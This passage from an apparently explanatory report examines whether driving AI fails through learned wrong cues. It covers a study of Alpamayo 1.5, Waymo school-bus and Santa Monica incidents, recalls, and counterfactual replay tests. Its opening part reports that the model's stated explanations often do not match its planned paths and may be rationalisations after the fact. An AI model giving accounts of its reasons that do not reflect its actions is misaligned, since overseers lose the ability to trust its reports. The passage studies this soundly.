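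Manalu and colleagues also erased from the images the object cited in a model's explanation as the reason for its action. The new explanations no longer mentioned the object, which is good evidence that the text responds to the images. But the paths did not always change with the explanations. In one scene, Alpamayo 1.5's explanation changed from nudging right around a stopped truck to nudging left for another vehicle, while its path stayed about the same.

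They also compared stated and actual direction, and those results look even worse. Of 155 paths that Alpamayo 1.5 described as going left or right, only 71 ended on the stated side. This count may overstate the problem, because a car that nudges right on a road bending left will still end up further to the left.

Newer reasoning models plan better in some rare scenes, but their explanations are poor evidence of which cue they used. The Check-Up found that Alpamayo 1.5's plans responded more to darkening than to a pedestrian, which is a reason to test directly which cue a model uses. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of these methods, warns that a coherent explanation may be a rationalisation after the fact.

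### Waymo cars and stopped school buses

A large fleet soon meets situations that a test programme would rarely include. Waymo's driverless cars were covering about two million miles a week by October 2025, according to NHTSA (2025), the US vehicle safety regulator. At that rate, a situation that arises once in a million miles comes up about twice a week.

On 22 September 2025 in Atlanta, a Waymo car approached from a side street a school bus that was stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. According to NHTSA, the car stopped at first, then drove around the front of the bus and along its other side while children were getting off. ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?* reports Waymo's explanation that the lights and stop sign weren't visible from the car's angle.

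In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo later traced a wider pattern of such incidents to an interaction in its software. Its cars have a feature to keep them from obstructing priority vehicles, including school buses. A software release dated 20 August changed how the cars predicted other road users' intentions. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus, and the car drove on to get out of the way.

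The cars had detected the bus and had stopped or begun to stop. The fault came from a mistaken prediction combined with a priority that was wrong for the situation. That cause is established, but it doesn't amount to causal confusion. A learned model may have made the prediction, but the report doesn't identify any feature of the scene that caused the error.

Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November so that staying stopped for a bus took priority over clearing its path. It reported 12 citations related to the fault and no collisions. It filed a recall in December.

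Violations continued in Austin, Texas. Topka, the director of NHTSA's defects office, had already asked Waymo about 19 incidents that the city's school district had documented. By late January, the district had counted 23, Blad (2026) reports in *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities*. CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses in Texas* reports that at least four of the Austin violations came after the update.

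One of those later incidents shows that a car's outward behaviour can be misleading. On 12 January 2026, a driverless Waymo was the first vehicle to stop for a bus in Austin, but it drove past the bus after four other cars had done so. An observer might have guessed that the Waymo was responding to the other cars, like the simulated car that seemed to set off with opposing vehicles at a red light.

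The record supports a different explanation, a mistake by a remote assistant. According to the National Transportation Safety Board's preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), the car sent the assistant a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant wrongly answered "No", and the car drove on. The board hasn't yet determined the probable cause, which may also include the decision to rely on a remote answer.

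On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into 2,895 vehicles to examine whether Waymo's software fix was adequate and what caused the incidents that followed it. Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports that most of the incidents NHTSA had identified happened after 17 November 2025. Waymo says it has received no citations since March.

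The count is enough to establish that the update did not end the problem, but not to measure how much it helped. The fault appeared about two months before the fix was complete, and about nine months of school followed the fix. Even if the update cut the weekly rate of incidents by three-quarters, there would still be slightly more incidents in the nine months after the fix than in the two months before it. NHTSA would need the number of bus encounters in each period to compare the rates.

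By the same arithmetic, pre-release testing could miss such a fault. Waymo says its cars handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week. If they failed in one of every 1,000 encounters, 300 tests would have a 74% chance of showing no failure, but a fleet with 3,000 encounters a week would average three violations a week.

### The child struck near a school

On 23 January 2026, a driverless Waymo hit a child near an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, during the morning drop-off. NHTSA (2026) reports that she ran across the street from behind a double-parked SUV, with other children and a crossing guard nearby. She had minor injuries.

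The NTSB's preliminary findings differ slightly. Land Line's *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus* (2026) reports that the pedestrian got out of the last of five cars queuing at a junction and crossed in front of it. The Waymo was travelling at 17 mph when it began to brake.

Waymo says that its car detected the child as soon as she began to emerge and slowed to under 6 mph before hitting her. Using its own model, the company estimates that an attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. If these figures are right, the car responded to the child, so the crash is a poor example of a policy that ignores people and holds its speed.

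NHTSA is asking whether the car should have been going more slowly before the child appeared. Waymo's comparison doesn't address this, because it starts with a human driver in the same situation. A school at drop-off time is a good reason for caution even when the road ahead looks clear. A policy trained to ignore everything except visible hazards would lack this caution.

Neither agency has established a cause, and the public documents describe no specific remedy. In a separate case, Claims Journal's *Tesla Faces Probe Over Claim of Robotaxis Speeding in School Zones* (2026) reports that US regulators are examining whether Tesla's driverless taxis exceed speed limits near schools.

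### Water, roadworks and dead traffic lights

Other recalls involve situations that are probably rare in training data. One of Waymo's 2026 recalls covers cars that might slow for standing water on faster roads and then drive into it. NHTSA says Waymo tightened its weather restrictions and updated its maps as an interim measure. Another covers cars that might enter a closed motorway construction zone and continue at speed. NHTSA says Waymo restricted motorway driving while it developed software to detect and avoid such zones.

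The cars in the construction recall behaved like the simulated planners that failed when a site lacked its usual cones or sign. But NHTSA's notice doesn't specify which cues the software used or whether anything was missing at the sites, so the cause may have been different. Both interim measures keep the cars away from the situation and don't show how they would behave in it.

In December 2025, Waymo cars froze and blocked traffic during a power failure in San Francisco. Lung and Carlson (2026), in *Why are Waymo vehicles failing to stop for school buses?*, attribute this to the traffic lights being out. The freezing could be a case of the inertia problem, but the cars could equally have been following a programmed instruction to wait in uncertain situations.

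NHTSA's investigation of Avride, a company that supplies robotaxis to Uber, covers 16 crashes in Dallas and Austin. Investigators saw in the videos that cars moved into occupied lanes, failed to slow behind other vehicles and hit stationary objects, according to the Dallas Observer's *Waymo suspends robotaxi operation in Dallas following scrutiny over software, safety*. The investigators wrote that the crashes may indicate "inappropriate assertiveness and insufficient competence". Learning the wrong cue is only one of many faults that could make a car drive this way.

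The public record probably underrepresents cases in which a car reacts needlessly. Cameras on Austin's school buses recorded cars that failed to stop, and the Santa Monica crash triggered a mandatory report. Braking at an empty crossing usually results in no citation or injury, so it is much less likely to appear in a regulator's files unless another vehicle hits the braking car.

### Evidence that would identify a learned cue

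None of these documents traces an incident to a learned cue. Doing so would require the recorded sensor data and the version of the software that was driving. Investigators would first replay the scene unchanged to check that the software made the same decision, then replay it with the suspected cue altered to see whether the decision changed.

For the January bus incident, the simplest test would be to change the remote assistant's answer from "No" to "Yes". If the car then stayed stopped, the wrong answer would explain why it moved. Investigators could next keep the "No" and remove the four passing cars. If the software still drove on, those cars were not necessary for its decision.

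In the Santa Monica case, one test would be to erase the other children and the crossing guard from the data for the seconds before the child appeared. If the car's approach speed stayed the same, the software had not treated them as a reason to slow down. This test wouldn't show which cue had set the speed. Finding that cue would require changing other candidates, such as the speed limit, the clear lane ahead or the car's own past motion.

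To make such edits for 157 objects that Alpamayo 1.5 had named, Manalu and colleagues needed masks for 1,332 frames, because each object appeared in several cameras and at several moments. They also discarded edits that left a trace, such as the red glow of an erased car's tail lights. On a car with LiDAR or radar, investigators would have to remove the object from those readings too. A second edit of similar size elsewhere in the image would show whether the software was reacting to the object or to the editing.

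Even if the decision changed, the response might not have come from training, since a programmer could have written a rule that used the same cue. The developer could settle this by checking which part of the software made the decision. If it was a trained model, engineers could look for the correlation in its training data, retrain it with examples that break the correlation and replay the incident. If the retrained model no longer responded to the cue and drove correctly, causal confusion would be a well-supported explanation.
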